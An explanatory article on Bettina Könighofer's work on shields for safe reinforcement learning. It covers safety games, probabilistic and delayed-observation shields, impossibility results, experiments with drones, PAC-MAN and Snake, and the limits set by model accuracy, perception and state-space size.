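# Bettina Könighofer on what shielding and formal verification can and cannot guarantee for learning systems

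## Who is Bettina Könighofer, and what is a shield?

Bettina Könighofer is a computer scientist and assistant professor of Formal Methods and Machine Learning at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz) in Austria. Formal methods are mathematical techniques for proving that a system meets its specification. Könighofer helped develop shielding, which applies such proofs to learning systems. A shield is a separate component that stops a learning system's unsafe actions before they take effect, both during training and in use.

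Könighofer works on safety rather than security. Birgit Baustädter (2026) explains in the TU Graz news article *Artificial Intelligence* that safety means a system does what it should and harms nobody, while security protects it from attackers. German uses the word *Sicherheit* for both. A shield keeps a drone from flying into a wall, for example, but does not protect it from hackers.

Könighofer came to machine learning from the verification of hardware and software. TU Graz lists her as an assistant on a European project about diagnosing and correcting errors in system designs, which ran from 2010 to 2012. She wrote her doctoral thesis, *Shield synthesis*, under Roderick Bloem at Graz. Baustädter's news article dates the thesis to 2018, but the biography printed with Könighofer's lecture *Safe Autonomous Agents via Shielding* (2026) dates the doctorate to 2020. The article may have confused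 the thesis with Könighofer's first paper on shields for learning agents, which appeared at a conference in 2018. She then led a group on trusted AI at the company LAMARR Security Research and joined the Graz faculty in 2023. In June 2026 the Austrian Science Fund gave her one million euros over five years to continue the work on shields, according to TU Graz (2026).

On her TU Graz page, Bettina Könighofer describes her main research question as how to prove correctness for systems too complex to verify. The standard tool, model checking, uses an algorithm to determine whether a model of a system can ever violate its specification. This works for a small controller, but mostly not for a neural network with millions of parameters. Könighofer does not try to verify such a network. In the university's press release, she calls understanding one as a whole "an extraordinarily difficult challenge".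 Instead, she leaves the network alone and uses a shield to check what it proposes to do. She told Baustädter that the shield calculates only whether the learning system's suggestion is safe, so "the entire system does not have to be verified".

A network can do harm only through the actions that reach the world, so if all of those actions come from a set that somebody has proved safe, it does not matter how the network chooses, or how well. But somebody still has to work out which actions are safe, and that takes knowledge of the world the system acts in. Shielding therefore requires an analysis of that world instead of the learner.

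### Why penalties are not enough

Most of Könighofer's work on shields concerns reinforcement learning, which is machine learning by trial and error. An agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the step. Over many attempts, the agent adjusts its policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, to maximize the reward it can expect. The program AlphaGo mastered the board game Go with such techniques.

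The danger comes from exploration. An agent learns what its actions do by trying them, so during training it has to try some whose consequences it cannot predict. A bad move in Go can lose the game, but a bad action by a delivery drone may lose the drone or hurt someone.

An obvious remedy is to subtract a large penalty from the reward whenever the agent crashes, which can help but does not guarantee safety. An agent that learns only from experience has to crash before it can learn from the penalty. After that, it still has to estimate from limited data how the penalty affects its total reward. An unsafe action can look best if that estimate is wrong, or if a shortcut earns enough reward to outweigh an occasional crash. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem, Jansen, Junges and Pranger, 2025), published in *Communications of the ACM*, notes that even an agent that has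 stopped exploring and acts on the best of its current knowledge may still choose an unsafe action. The article sorts research on safe reinforcement learning into three families: reshaping the reward, adding a second cost function as a constraint, and blocking unsafe actions at the moment of execution. Shielding belongs to the third family.

### What goes into a shield

An engineer needs a safety specification and an environment model to compute a shield. The specification is a formal statement of what must never happen, such as "the drone never collides with a building". It is separate from the reward, which expresses what the agent should achieve, and the engineer can change the reward without changing the shield. Safety specifications can also involve time. For example, "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds" is a safety specification because a finite stretch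 of behaviour is enough to show a violation.

The environment model describes the states the world can be in and how actions change them. It is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible states at the next time step. In reinforcement learning an MDP also includes rewards, but a shield does not use them. In the drone example of the 2025 article, the model can also leave out the temperature and the drone's destination, because neither affects collisions. Such a reduced model is called an abstraction, and it can be small enough for exact computation even when the full problem of flying well is not.

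### Before the agent or after it

A shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. At each step, a pre-shield gives the agent a list of the safe actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and replaces it only if it is unsafe.

With a pre-shield, the learning algorithm makes the final choice of action and in effect learns in a world without the unsafe actions. But the algorithm must be able to accept a list of forbidden actions. Several popular algorithms have versions that can, but a pre-shield can be hard to add to the others. A post-shield can be added to almost any agent. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2017) point out that it works even on an agent that has finished learning and follows a fixed policy. Such an agent needs no information about the shield.

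However, replacing actions interferes with learning. Suppose a drone chooses to fly east into a building, and the post-shield sends it north instead, which brings it closer to its target and earns a reward. If the learner credits that reward to "east", it learns that flying into the building is rewarded. The 2025 article therefore recommends tying the reward to the action the shield selected, because that action produced the result.

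Alshiekh and colleagues offer two options for how the learner should treat the rejected action. It can assign the action a punishment, so that it learns to avoid the action even though no crash occurred. Or it can give the action the same reward as its replacement. The second option looks like the mistake just described, and the agent may end up with a policy full of unsafe choices. They argue that this does no harm as long as the shield replaces each unsafe choice with a safe one. Under either option, the shield has to stay on after training, because even punishment does not guarantee that the final policy is free of unsafe actions.

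A post-shield can also slow exploration by overriding the agent's choices too crudely. Having the agent submit a ranked list of actions instead of a single action helps. The shield then picks the highest-ranked safe action, and chooses one outside the list only when every action on it is unsafe.

### Computing a shield with an absolute guarantee

The strictest kind of shield guarantees that the agent never violates the specification, provided the model is correct. Other shields only keep the probability of a violation low. To get the absolute guarantee, Könighofer and her co-authors ignore the probabilities in the MDP, so an outcome with a one-in-a-million chance counts as much as a likely one. They turn the MDP into a safety game in which the environment is an opponent. The agent picks an action, the environment picks any of the possible outcomes, and the agent loses if the play ever reaches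 an unsafe state.

The algorithm then works backwards from disaster:

1. Put all the unsafe states into a set of dangerous states.
2. Look for states in which every action gives the environment at least one outcome inside the set. Add them, because from there the environment can force the agent in.
3. Repeat the second step until it finds nothing new.
4. The states left over form the winning region. In each of them, allow exactly those actions whose every possible outcome is again in the winning region.

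Every state in the winning region has at least one action that is certain to keep the agent inside, because the second step would have added any state without one to the dangerous states. So an agent that starts in the region and takes only these allowed actions stays there forever, whatever the environment does. Computing the region takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works this through for a drone on a grid. Columns have numbers and rows have letters, so that north of cell 4A lies 4B and east of it lies 5A. Cells 5A and 5B hold buildings. A southwest wind may push the drone off course to the northeast. In the part of the grid that the authors spell out, the drone can fly north or east:

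| Cell | Action | Where the drone goes on course | Where the wind can take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4A | North | 4B | 5B (crash) |
| 4A | East | 5A (crash) | 5B (crash) |
| 3A | North | 3B | 4B |
| 3A | East | 4A | 4B |

The set starts with 5A and 5B. In the first round the algorithm examines 4A. Flying east from there means a crash with or without wind. Flying north is safe in still air, but a gust can push the drone into 5B. Both actions can lead into the set, so 4A is dangerous, even though nothing has gone wrong there yet. This rules out flying east from 3A, since that can end in 4A. The wind can carry the drone from 3A to 4B under either action, so if 4B enters the set, 3A follows in the next round. The paper's map shows three such rounds, marking the cells from which the environment can force a crash in one, two and three steps.

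The shield therefore acts early, which is most of its value. Alshiekh and colleagues compare it to a car heading for a cliff, which has to brake long before the edge. They also give the example of a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres a second, up to 1 litre a second flows out, and the valve must stay in its new position for three seconds after each switch. The shield they compute forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because at 94, three seconds of full inflow with no outflow would bring the tank to 100. At the low end, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which the tank may lose 3 litres. Solving the game produces the limits of 93 and 4 litres, which are not in the specification.

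A shield blocks an action if a violation of a critical property could become unavoidable after it, which may be many steps before the violation itself. Könighofer's university page describes a shield as a module that "interferes if and only if a critical property is violated", but a shield that did this literally would act too late to prevent the violation.

When the winning region is empty or does not contain the agent's starting state, no shield can give the guarantee. The practical answer in the 2025 article is to lower the safety requirement, if the application allows it.

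### From traffic lights to learning agents

Shields were originally developed for hardware design, not learning systems. In *Shield Synthesis* (2015), Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues describe an engineer who has a complex circuit and a few critical properties that model checking cannot prove, because the design is too large or a supplier will not share the source code. Reactive synthesis generates a correct design automatically from a specification, but the specification must be complete, and writing one can be as hard as building the circuit. A shield needs only the critical properties, a shorter specification that Könighofer called "small & sweet" in slides for a 2019 talk, *Shield Synthesis for AI*.

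Their example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may be very elaborate, with sensors for cars, buttons for pedestrians and adjustments for the weather. The two roads must never have green at once, and both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. The shield for these two rules is two lines of logic. The highway gets green if the controller signals green for it and no emergency vehicle is coming. The farm road gets green if the controller signals green for it but not for the highway, and no emergency vehicle is coming. A third rule is that green may not pass from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. To enforce it, the shield needs a memory of the previous lights, and they build shields for rules like that by solving safety games.

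They require a shield to be correct and to interfere minimally, changing the controller's output only when it must and as little as possible. Without the second requirement, a shield could satisfy all three rules by holding every light at red forever. They also saw a use for shields in certification, since an inspector could examine the small shield, or the procedure that generates it, instead of the large design. Könighofer still lists certification by engineers as a goal on her TU Graz page, now for urban driving and intelligent medical devices.

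The traffic-light shield needs no model of the road because its rules concern signals that it can set itself. To prevent collisions, however, a shield has to predict events it doesn't directly control. So when Alshiekh and colleagues applied shielding to reinforcement learning, they added an abstraction of the environment to the specification. Their paper, published online in 2017 and at the AAAI conference in 2018, also introduced the two placements of the shield, called "preemptive" and "post-posed". The 2025 article traces shields for reinforcement learning to a different paper, *Shield synthesis* (Könighofer, Alshiekh and colleagues, 2017), but that paper's abstract describes correcting a system's erroneous outputs, much as in 2015. The learning setup described above is from Alshiekh and colleagues.

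Könighofer and her co-authors relate the basic idea of shielding to supervisory control theory, which Ramadge and Wonham set out in the 1980s and in which a high-level controller disables some of a lower-level controller's actions. They also credit Fulton and Platzer with independently developing a related method, justified speculative control, published in 2018. Fulton and Platzer worked with continuous quantities instead of a finite grid of states, and used a theorem prover (software for constructing and checking mathematical proofs) instead of solving games as the Graz group did.

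## What does a shield guarantee, and what does its caution cost?

A shield computed from a safety game gives an absolute guarantee of safety, however badly the agent has learned, as long as the environment model is correct and the agent starts in the winning region. The guarantee does not depend on the probabilities in the model, so an engineer can get it even with too little data to estimate them.

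Könighofer and her co-authors concede in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that considering only the worst case, regardless of its probability, may be overly conservative. Sensors and motors, for example, seldom fail but can cause a catastrophe when they do. A model without these failures is too optimistic, but one in which they can always happen is too pessimistic to yield a useful shield. Similarly, a drone cannot rule out a collision with another aircraft that flies erratically enough. For such cases, the researchers compute shields that allow a small risk.

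### Limiting the risk of each action

The risk of an action is the probability that the agent will reach an unsafe state after it, assuming the agent then behaves as safely as possible. The shield calculates this risk over a limited number of future steps, the horizon h. Without this limit, almost any unavoidable hazard would make the risk 100%. For example, a failure with a 0.1% chance per step has a 63% chance of occurring within 1,000 steps and a 99% chance within 5,000. Könighofer and her co-authors suggest setting h to the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure.

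Let x(s, h) be the lowest probability, over all ways of acting, of reaching an unsafe state from state s within h steps. The algorithm computes it recursively:

- If s is unsafe, x(s, h) = 1.
- If s is not unsafe and no steps remain, x(s, 0) = 0.
- Otherwise, x(s, h) is the minimum over all actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′, h − 1), where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and P(s, a, s′) is the probability of moving to s′.

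The sum in the last line is the risk of action a. The computation takes time proportional to the number of states, the number of actions and the horizon. If the exact values are too hard to compute, upper bounds also work, because they can only make the shield stricter.

The shield allows an action if its risk is at most a threshold ε. In the drone example, suppose a gust pushes the drone off course 5% of the time. Flying north from cell 4A then has a 5% chance of an immediate crash. The safety game rules out 4A, but a shield with ε = 0.05 and a horizon of one step lets the drone fly north.

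The winning region now consists of the states with at least one allowed action, and the agent can leave it. An action's risk is an average over its outcomes, so an allowed action can still lead to a state where every action's risk exceeds ε. The engineer has to define a fallback for that case, either a fixed action such as braking or landing, or a rule that the shield allows only the safest action available.

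### Why small risks add up

Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the risk of the whole run. The 2025 article shows this with a chain of four states in which the agent chooses between two actions, A and B. A is harmless, while B leads to a bad state with probability 0.1 and otherwise moves the agent along the chain. The specification allows a probability of at most 0.1 of reaching a bad state within four steps.

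The shield guarantees only that a safe enough continuation exists, and the agent need not take it. One use of B meets the specification, but the shield allows B at every step because the agent could always play A from then on. An agent that plays B four times reaches a bad state with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 0.34. The article does not calculate this number, but it follows from the diagram, which gives B a risk of 0.1 in all four states.

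The paper calls this the clear downside of its rule and considers two alternatives. One is to remember past risks and allow B only if the agent has not used it before. Such policies are hard to compute and tend to be conservative, since they block an action because of an earlier risk even if that risk caused no harm. The other is to forbid B altogether. That works in this chain, but in general it can leave the agent with no permitted action even when safe policies exist.

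*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020), an earlier paper by most of the same group, discusses a stricter rule that can leave an agent with no allowed actions. The rule assumes the agent will make the worst possible choices later. In the chain, it would block even the harmless action A in the first state, because an agent that then played B three times would run a risk of 0.27.

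The objection to counting past risks is reasonable for a drone in mid-flight, since surviving one gust does not make the next more dangerous. But a crash risk limit of 0.1 per mission covers all missions, including those that ended at the first gust. A regulator cannot tell from ε how many drones will crash. For example, an agent that took a new 5% risk at each of 20 steps would crash with probability 0.64.

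### No shield can do both

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always limit the risk of the whole run and still leave every safe policy untouched. Sebastian Junges co-wrote both this paper and the 2025 article.

Their proof uses a small example in which a fair coin sends the agent to a left or a right room. Each room offers a harmless action and a harmful one that always leads to a bad state. The specification allows a probability of at most 0.5 of reaching a bad state, so a policy can choose the harmful action in one room but not in both.

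1. Suppose the agent is in the left room and chooses the harmful action. If the shield blocks it, the shield interferes with the policy that is harmful only on the left, which is safe.
2. If the shield allows it, the shield must block the harmful action in the right room. Otherwise an agent that chose it in both rooms would be certain to reach a bad state.
3. But then the shield interferes with the policy that is harmful only on the right, which is just as safe.

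The two aims conflict because a shield observes only one run, while the specification also covers what the agent would have done if the coin had landed the other way. A similar world exists for every limit strictly between 0 and 1. At a limit of 0, the absolute shield achieves both aims.

Heck and colleagues then describe an optimistic shield, which assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible wherever this run did not go. Whenever the agent takes more risk than necessary, the shield multiplies the extra risk by the probability of having got that far and adds the result to a tally. In the chain, the first B uses up the whole allowance of 0.1. A second would add 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the shield blocks it. In the two rooms, however, the harmful action adds 0.5 to the tally in either room, which is within the limit each time, so the shield never stops an agent that would choose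 it in both. The optimistic shield leaves every safe policy untouched but does not ensure that the agent stays within the limit.

The pessimistic shield assumes the worst about the places this run did not visit, so it blocks the harmful action in both rooms. It always keeps to the limit but also blocks many safe policies. A saturated shield lies between the two. It keeps to the limit, but allowing any further policy would break it. In the example, it could permit the harmful action on the left and forbid it on the right, or the reverse.

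Saturated shields always exist, but Heck and colleagues have no algorithm that computes one directly. They work toward one by checking the agent's past choices one at a time, allowing a choice if even the most dangerous policy the shield would then permit stays within the limit. They can do this offline from a log, or online between training episodes. The online version blocks a new choice at first and may allow it from the next episode on. Updating the shield during an episode would bring back the failure of the two rooms.

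They tested δ-shields, which Jansen and colleagues had introduced, for comparison. A δ-shield compares each action with the safest one available instead of using a fixed threshold like ε. In the original version, δ times the action's risk must not exceed the risk of the safest action. With δ = 0.5, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest, so the shield allows a risk of up to 0.6 when the safest action's risk is 0.3, but allows only risk-free actions when one is available. The agent always has at least one action left, but Jansen and colleagues acknowledged that a series of bad choices could still violate safety with high probability. A second version allows actions whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by up to a fixed amount.

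The table shows results for two drone-delivery tasks, on grids of 13 × 8 and 21 × 15 cells. The agent pursued reward and ignored safety, and the limit on the probability of reaching a bad state was 0.2.

| Shield | Small grid: probability of a bad state | Small grid: actions allowed | Large grid: probability of a bad state | Large grid: actions allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.240 | 100% | 0.912 | 100% |
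| Absolute | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 16.0% |
| Pessimistic | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 16.0% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% | 0.586 | 96.7% |
| δ-shield, original | 0.000 | 20.7% | 0.000 | 16.0% |
| δ-shield, fixed extra risk | 0.240 | 100% | 0.139 | 91.5% |
| Built offline | 0.200 | 65.6% | 0.200 | 74.3% |
| Built online | 0.160 | 53.8% | 0.197 | 73.3% |

The pessimistic shield was no more permissive than the absolute one, and the optimistic shield exceeded the limit on both grids. The shields built from the agent's own behaviour stayed within the limit and allowed more than half of its actions. On the large grid, the δ-shield with fixed extra risk had fewer violations and allowed more actions than these shields. But on the small grid the same rule blocked no actions, and an engineer could not have predicted this difference from the rule alone.

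The constructed shields also have drawbacks. The offline shields used a million steps of recorded behaviour, although most came close to their final permissiveness after 40,000. The online shield handled 700 to 900 checks a second on the two drone grids, while the absolute shield handled 2,200 to 2,700. Neither kind was noticeably more permissive than the absolute shield when the agent acted at random on the small grid. Heck and colleagues did not test the ε rule itself.

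### Giving the agent a risk budget

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, limit the risk over the whole run by changing the problem that the agent learns to solve. They assume that the engineer knows the safety-relevant part of the MDP. They add a safety level to each state, which is the maximum allowed probability of reaching an unsafe state from there. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a safety level for each possible next state. The average of these levels, weighted by the states' probabilities, must not exceed the current level, and no level may be lower than the lowest risk achievable from its state.

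In the chain, an agent with a budget of 0.1 that plays B has used it up and must play A from then on. In the two rooms, an agent with a budget of 0.5 has to divide it before the coin lands. It can reserve the whole budget for one room or split it between them, but it cannot reserve the whole budget for both. This gets around the impossibility proof because the agent commits in advance, whereas a shield of the kind Heck and colleagues study has to evaluate each choice as it comes.

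Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy learned in this way that depends only on the current state and its safety level stays within the safety limit. They also prove that the best such policy earns as much reward as the best safe policy of the original problem, provided the lowest risks are exact. But the agent has more to learn, and in their experiments it usually learned slightly more slowly than the same algorithm without a shield. It learned much more slowly in two tasks where it had to cross a bridge or go around lava. In those two tasks, the unshielded agent took a direct route to the goal that the safety limit ruled out.

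*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a shield for models that give a set of possible values for the transition probabilities. The shield allows every safe policy and no others, with safety judged by the worst values in the set. This guarantee is compatible with Heck and colleagues' impossibility result, despite the apparent conflict, if the agent must again commit its risk in advance.

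### Two drones, with and without shields

The 2025 article describes two experiments on the practical downsides of caution. Both use a pre-shield and a simulated delivery drone on a grid. The drone is rewarded for reaching its target and penalized for each step and for violating safety.

In the first experiment, a second drone shares the grid. The absolute shield was computed on the assumption that this drone actively tries to collide with the first, so the guarantee covers anything it might do. Averaged over five training runs, the shielded agent learned in a fraction of the time the unshielded one needed, and it never violated safety. Avoiding the other drone was the hard part of the task, and the shield handled that from the start. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions and earned a similar reward, so the shield's caution reduced the reward little or not at all.

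The second experiment replaced the other drone with wind. Each cell had its own wind direction, and the wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%. The shields had a lookahead of 20 steps, with ε set to 0, 0.03 or 0.05. A lower ε meant fewer crashes, but the two shields that allowed some risk led to faster learning and a higher reward than the shield with ε = 0 or no shield.

This is because the agents took different routes. The unshielded agent learned the shortest and narrowest route, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. With ε = 0, the agent flew all the way around the building, which was safe but took many steps. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly more distance from the walls than the unshielded agent. A threshold of 0.03 rules out any move that a single gust could turn into a crash, since a gust has a probability of 0.05. It can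 still allow a move that would lead to a crash only after two gusts in a row, which have a probability of about 0.0025, while a threshold of 0 rules out that move too.

The two losing agents fell short for different reasons. The shield with ε = 0 removed the better route, so its agent could not have learned it however long it trained. The unshielded agent could take that route but failed to learn it in about 400,000 steps. A shield can only remove options, so it cannot raise the best reward an agent could in principle achieve, but it can help an agent with limited experience get closer to that reward.

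### When a shield helps learning

Shields tend to help most when rewards are rare. An agent that keeps crashing seldom reaches its goal and learns little about how to get there, while a shielded agent spends that time in safe states. The reward can also be simpler, because the agent does not have to learn what the shield already enforces.

Jansen and colleagues found large gains of this kind in the arcade game PAC-MAN, where the player collects dots in a maze and avoids ghosts. They used a δ-shield with a horizon of ten steps and trained the agent for 300 episodes. In a small maze with one ghost, the share of games won during training rose from 4% without a shield to 84% with one. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the agent won no games with or without the shield, although the shield raised the average score from −129 to 340. A horizon of ten steps was too short to keep the player from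 being surrounded. In a second test, with forklift robots in a warehouse, the shield covered only the crossings nearest the crowded exit. Shielding two crossings raised the success rate from 16% to 31%, and shielding eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more than eight had little additional effect.

But a shield can also slow learning. Könighofer and her co-authors point out that visiting unsafe states can help an agent understand its task and generalize from it, and that a restrictive shield may keep the agent from finding the best policy. A post-shield also disturbs the link between actions and rewards.

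A learning algorithm that converges on MDPs, meaning that it settles on a policy, also converges with a shield whose rules stay fixed, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP. The policy it finds may be worse than the best one without a shield, as the detour with ε = 0 shows.

The 2025 article also suggests changing the threshold during training, so that the shield can become stricter when the agent starts to approach unsafe regions and looser as the agent becomes more proficient. Jansen and colleagues instead loosened their shield when the agent stopped making progress and restored the old setting once it made progress again. Changing the threshold takes little computation, because the shield stores the risks in a table and only has to compare them with the new value. But the convergence argument requires fixed rules, so it doesn't apply while the threshold is changing.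 A looser threshold also permits riskier actions, however skilled the agent has become.

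## What must be known about the world for the guarantee to hold?

Every guarantee so far has been about a model. Whether a real drone avoids the walls also depends on how well the specification, the model and the sensors match the world.

### Writing down what must never happen

A shield enforces only its specification. If an engineer forbids a drone from hitting buildings but forgets power lines, the shield will let the drone fly into a power line. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) point out in their survey of the field, *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, that safety is hard to define mathematically for some tasks. One of their examples is a robot that has to touch a person. Banning all contact would rule out the task, so somebody has to specify which kinds of contact are harmful.

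Some requirements are also harder to enforce than others. A finite record of a flight can prove that the drone violated "never collide", but not that it violated "eventually arrive", which is a liveness property, because a drone that has wandered for an hour may still arrive. Adding a deadline of, say, 30 minutes turns the requirement into a safety specification, since anyone can check at the deadline whether the drone has arrived.

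No single action violates "eventually arrive", but a shield can still block actions that make arrival impossible, such as a detour that would drain the battery. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, blocking these actions is enough for the agent to arrive eventually if its exploration eventually tries every allowed action. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) prove a similar result in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, but it doesn't limit how long the agent may take. In one of their test worlds, the agent has to reach a door without being caught by a faster robot. An agent acting at random reached the door about 1% of the time without a shield and 8% of the time with one.

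If the agent does not explore in this way, the shield has to push it towards the goal, but it is unclear when. Any intervention may be premature, because the agent might have reached the goal on its own a little later. One approach is to penalize both violating the property and interfering, and to weigh the two penalties against each other.

### Errors in the model and in perception

A shield offers no protection against a hazard that the model marks as harmless or an outcome that the model leaves out. For example, if the model doesn't include gusts of wind, the shield may allow an action that ends in a crash on a windy day.

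Errors in the other direction are less serious. Carr and colleagues prove that a shield against unsafe states remains correct if its model contains events that never happen, as long as it contains every event that can. An engineer in doubt can therefore make the model too pessimistic and accept a more conservative shield. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023), which Könighofer co-wrote, applies this approach to cars in the driving simulator CARLA, using a model that overestimates acceleration and underestimates braking power. Even so, rounding the car's continuous motion to a grid caused errors, and in tests with pedestrians the car occasionally entered states in which the shield had no safe action. The car never violated the specification, but the proof no longer covered it in those states.

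Perception is another source of error. According to the 2025 article, a shield ensures that the agent never reaches a state marked "collision", but it cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Somebody has to write a function that translates each observation, such as a camera image, into a state of the model. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, call this function τ. In a simple grid world it only copies the agent's coordinates, while for a coarser model it has to round continuous measurements. The proof that the shield is correct does not cover τ. If the camera misses a pedestrian, or τ rounds a distance the wrong way, the shield looks up the wrong state and may allow an action that is unsafe in the real one.

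An observation can also be accurate but late. A car that detects a pedestrian after a delay must be safe for every position the pedestrian could have reached in the meantime. Cano Córdoba and colleagues compute shields for this case, given an upper limit on the delay. Their algorithm first solves the ordinary safety game, then solves it again for a delay of one step, two steps and so on, using only the last observed state and the actions the agent has taken since. If the agent cannot stay safe from a state with a short delay, it cannot with a longer one, so the algorithm removes such states as it goes.

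In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the delay. For two cars approaching an intersection, the computation took 13 seconds with a delay of half a second and 167 seconds with a delay of a second and a half. The shields for longer delays made the car brake earlier, and the car avoided a collision in every scenario tested. The delay also made the shields more conservative. In a second test, a robot collected treasures on a grid while a child chased it. Raising the delay from zero to three steps reduced the robot's average score from 42.5 treasures to 26.8 and increased the shield's interventions from 91 to 122 per game.

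### When the agent sees only part of the world

Often the agent cannot observe the full state even without a delay. The standard model for this is a partially observable MDP (POMDP), in which the agent receives observations that may fit several states. It has to work out from its past observations and actions how likely each state is, and these probabilities together are called a belief. Even a world with two states has infinitely many possible beliefs, because the probability of the first state can be any number from 0 to 1. A policy has to choose an action for each one. Computing the best policy is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can do it for every POMDP.

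Absolute safety is easier because the exact probabilities do not matter. Carr and colleagues track only the set of states the agent might be in. A world with n states has at most 2ⁿ such sets, a large but finite number. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe from every set that might result. For example, a drone that may be in either of two cells can take only actions that are safe in both. In the 2025 article, Könighofer and her co-authors explain the general principle that a shield can keep an agent safe by allowing only some of the safe actions when computing all of them is too hard.

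Carr and colleagues, who include two of Könighofer's co-authors but not Könighofer herself, tested this early on in six small grid worlds. The tasks included avoiding moving robots and crossing a grid without running out of fuel. In each world they trained a standard learning algorithm for 5,000 episodes. In two further variants, they removed the shield after 1,000 episodes, either suddenly or by applying it less and less often. The table shows the average number of violations across the six worlds, counting at most one per episode.

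| Training | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield removed gradually | 27 | 5 |

The shield needed only a list of the possible transitions, not their probabilities. But the worlds were tiny, with 331 and 270 states in two of them.

### Too many states

The number of states in a model is the product of the number of values each feature can take. In the intersection model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, each car has 51 possible distances from the crossing and 21 possible speeds, or 1,071 combinations. Two cars have 1,071², or about 1.1 million. A third car would raise the total to about 1.2 billion.

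Leaving out a feature shrinks the model by the same logic, so dropping a temperature variable with 50 levels would make the model 50 times smaller. But the engineer has to be right that temperature never affects safety, and the shield cannot check this. In their survey, Könighofer and colleagues warn that simplified models can make a system more conservative and may be incorrect for complex applications.

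The 2025 article says that current methods can handle environments with billions of states but that real applications may need far more. It cites the paper in which Jansen and colleagues introduced the PAC-MAN shields. They computed the shield for one ghost, which took about six hours on a laptop, and combined the results for several ghosts during play instead of analysing four ghosts in a single model. So the figure does not mean that an engineer can compute a shield for any model with a billion states.

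Most of those states never come up in a given run, and online shielding avoids computing them. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) develops the method for agents that decide only occasionally, such as a robot that chooses a direction at each crossing. While the robot travels down a corridor, the shield builds a small model of the situations that could arise at the next crossing and for a limited number of steps after it, including every move that other agents might make in the meantime. A model checker then computes the risk of each direction, and the shield blocks the risky ones when the robot arrives. If another agent commits to a route before then, the shield can repeat the calculation with less uncertainty.

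They tested this on a two-player version of the game Snake. Looking up to 17 steps ahead took less than a second in all their measurements. The time grew exponentially with the number of steps but hardly at all with the length of the snakes, although longer snakes greatly increase the number of game positions. An agent that trained and played with the shield won 96 of 100 games, compared with 54 for an agent without one.

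The method has no upper limit on computing time, so the agent must be able to wait if the shield has not finished. This works for a robot in a corridor but not for a drone in a gust of wind. If the agent has to decide at every step, the shield has almost no time to compute, and the small models grow too large.

The Snake experiments also show that an agent trained with a shield can do worse when the shield is switched off than an agent trained without one. In 1,000 games without a shield, the agent trained without one won 870, while an agent trained with one won only 698. Penalizing the shielded agent for each blocked action during training raised this to at most 776. With the shield on, all the agents won between 906 and 925 games. Könighofer and colleagues conclude that the shield is also needed in operation. The gradual removal in Carr and colleagues' experiment worked much better, though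 it still left a few violations. It probably worked better because their agents met some unsafe outcomes while the shield was still preventing most of them.

Continuous systems, such as a car with exact positions and speeds, have infinitely many states. For many of them, no algorithm can compute a shield that allows every safe action, as the 2022 survey explains. Researchers therefore simplify the dynamics, divide the continuous space into a grid or accept a more restrictive shield. With several learning agents, one central shield can check their joint actions, or several shields can each cover some of the agents. Most verification problems become undecidable when the agents are distributed.

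### Learning the model from data

Reinforcement learning is most attractive where nobody has a good model of the environment, which is also where shielding is hardest to apply. According to the survey, most AI methods are meant to work without a model, while most formal methods require one. If the dynamics of the environment are completely unknown, nobody can guarantee that even the first step is safe.

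In her July 2026 lecture, Könighofer called an accurate world model the "central assumption" of shielding and set out to revisit it and to cover recent progress in learning such models. *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022), which she wrote with Tappler, Pranger and others, had already used an algorithm that infers a finite-state model from observed behaviour.

A learned model is an estimate, so a guarantee based on it is weaker. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) examines a favourable case, in which the engineer knows every possible outcome of each action but not the probabilities. As the agent explores, the algorithm estimates a range for each probability and regularly recomputes the shield. If the estimated risk of an action is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a robust shield uses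 the 30% figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the 10% figure and allows it.

Only one of the three estimation methods they compare gives a guarantee from finite data. In their experiments, its ranges all contain the true probabilities with 90% confidence, so a robust shield based on these ranges is sound with at least that confidence. But the method needs so much data that the ranges sometimes stay too wide to be useful. Their default method narrows the ranges faster but gives no such guarantee.

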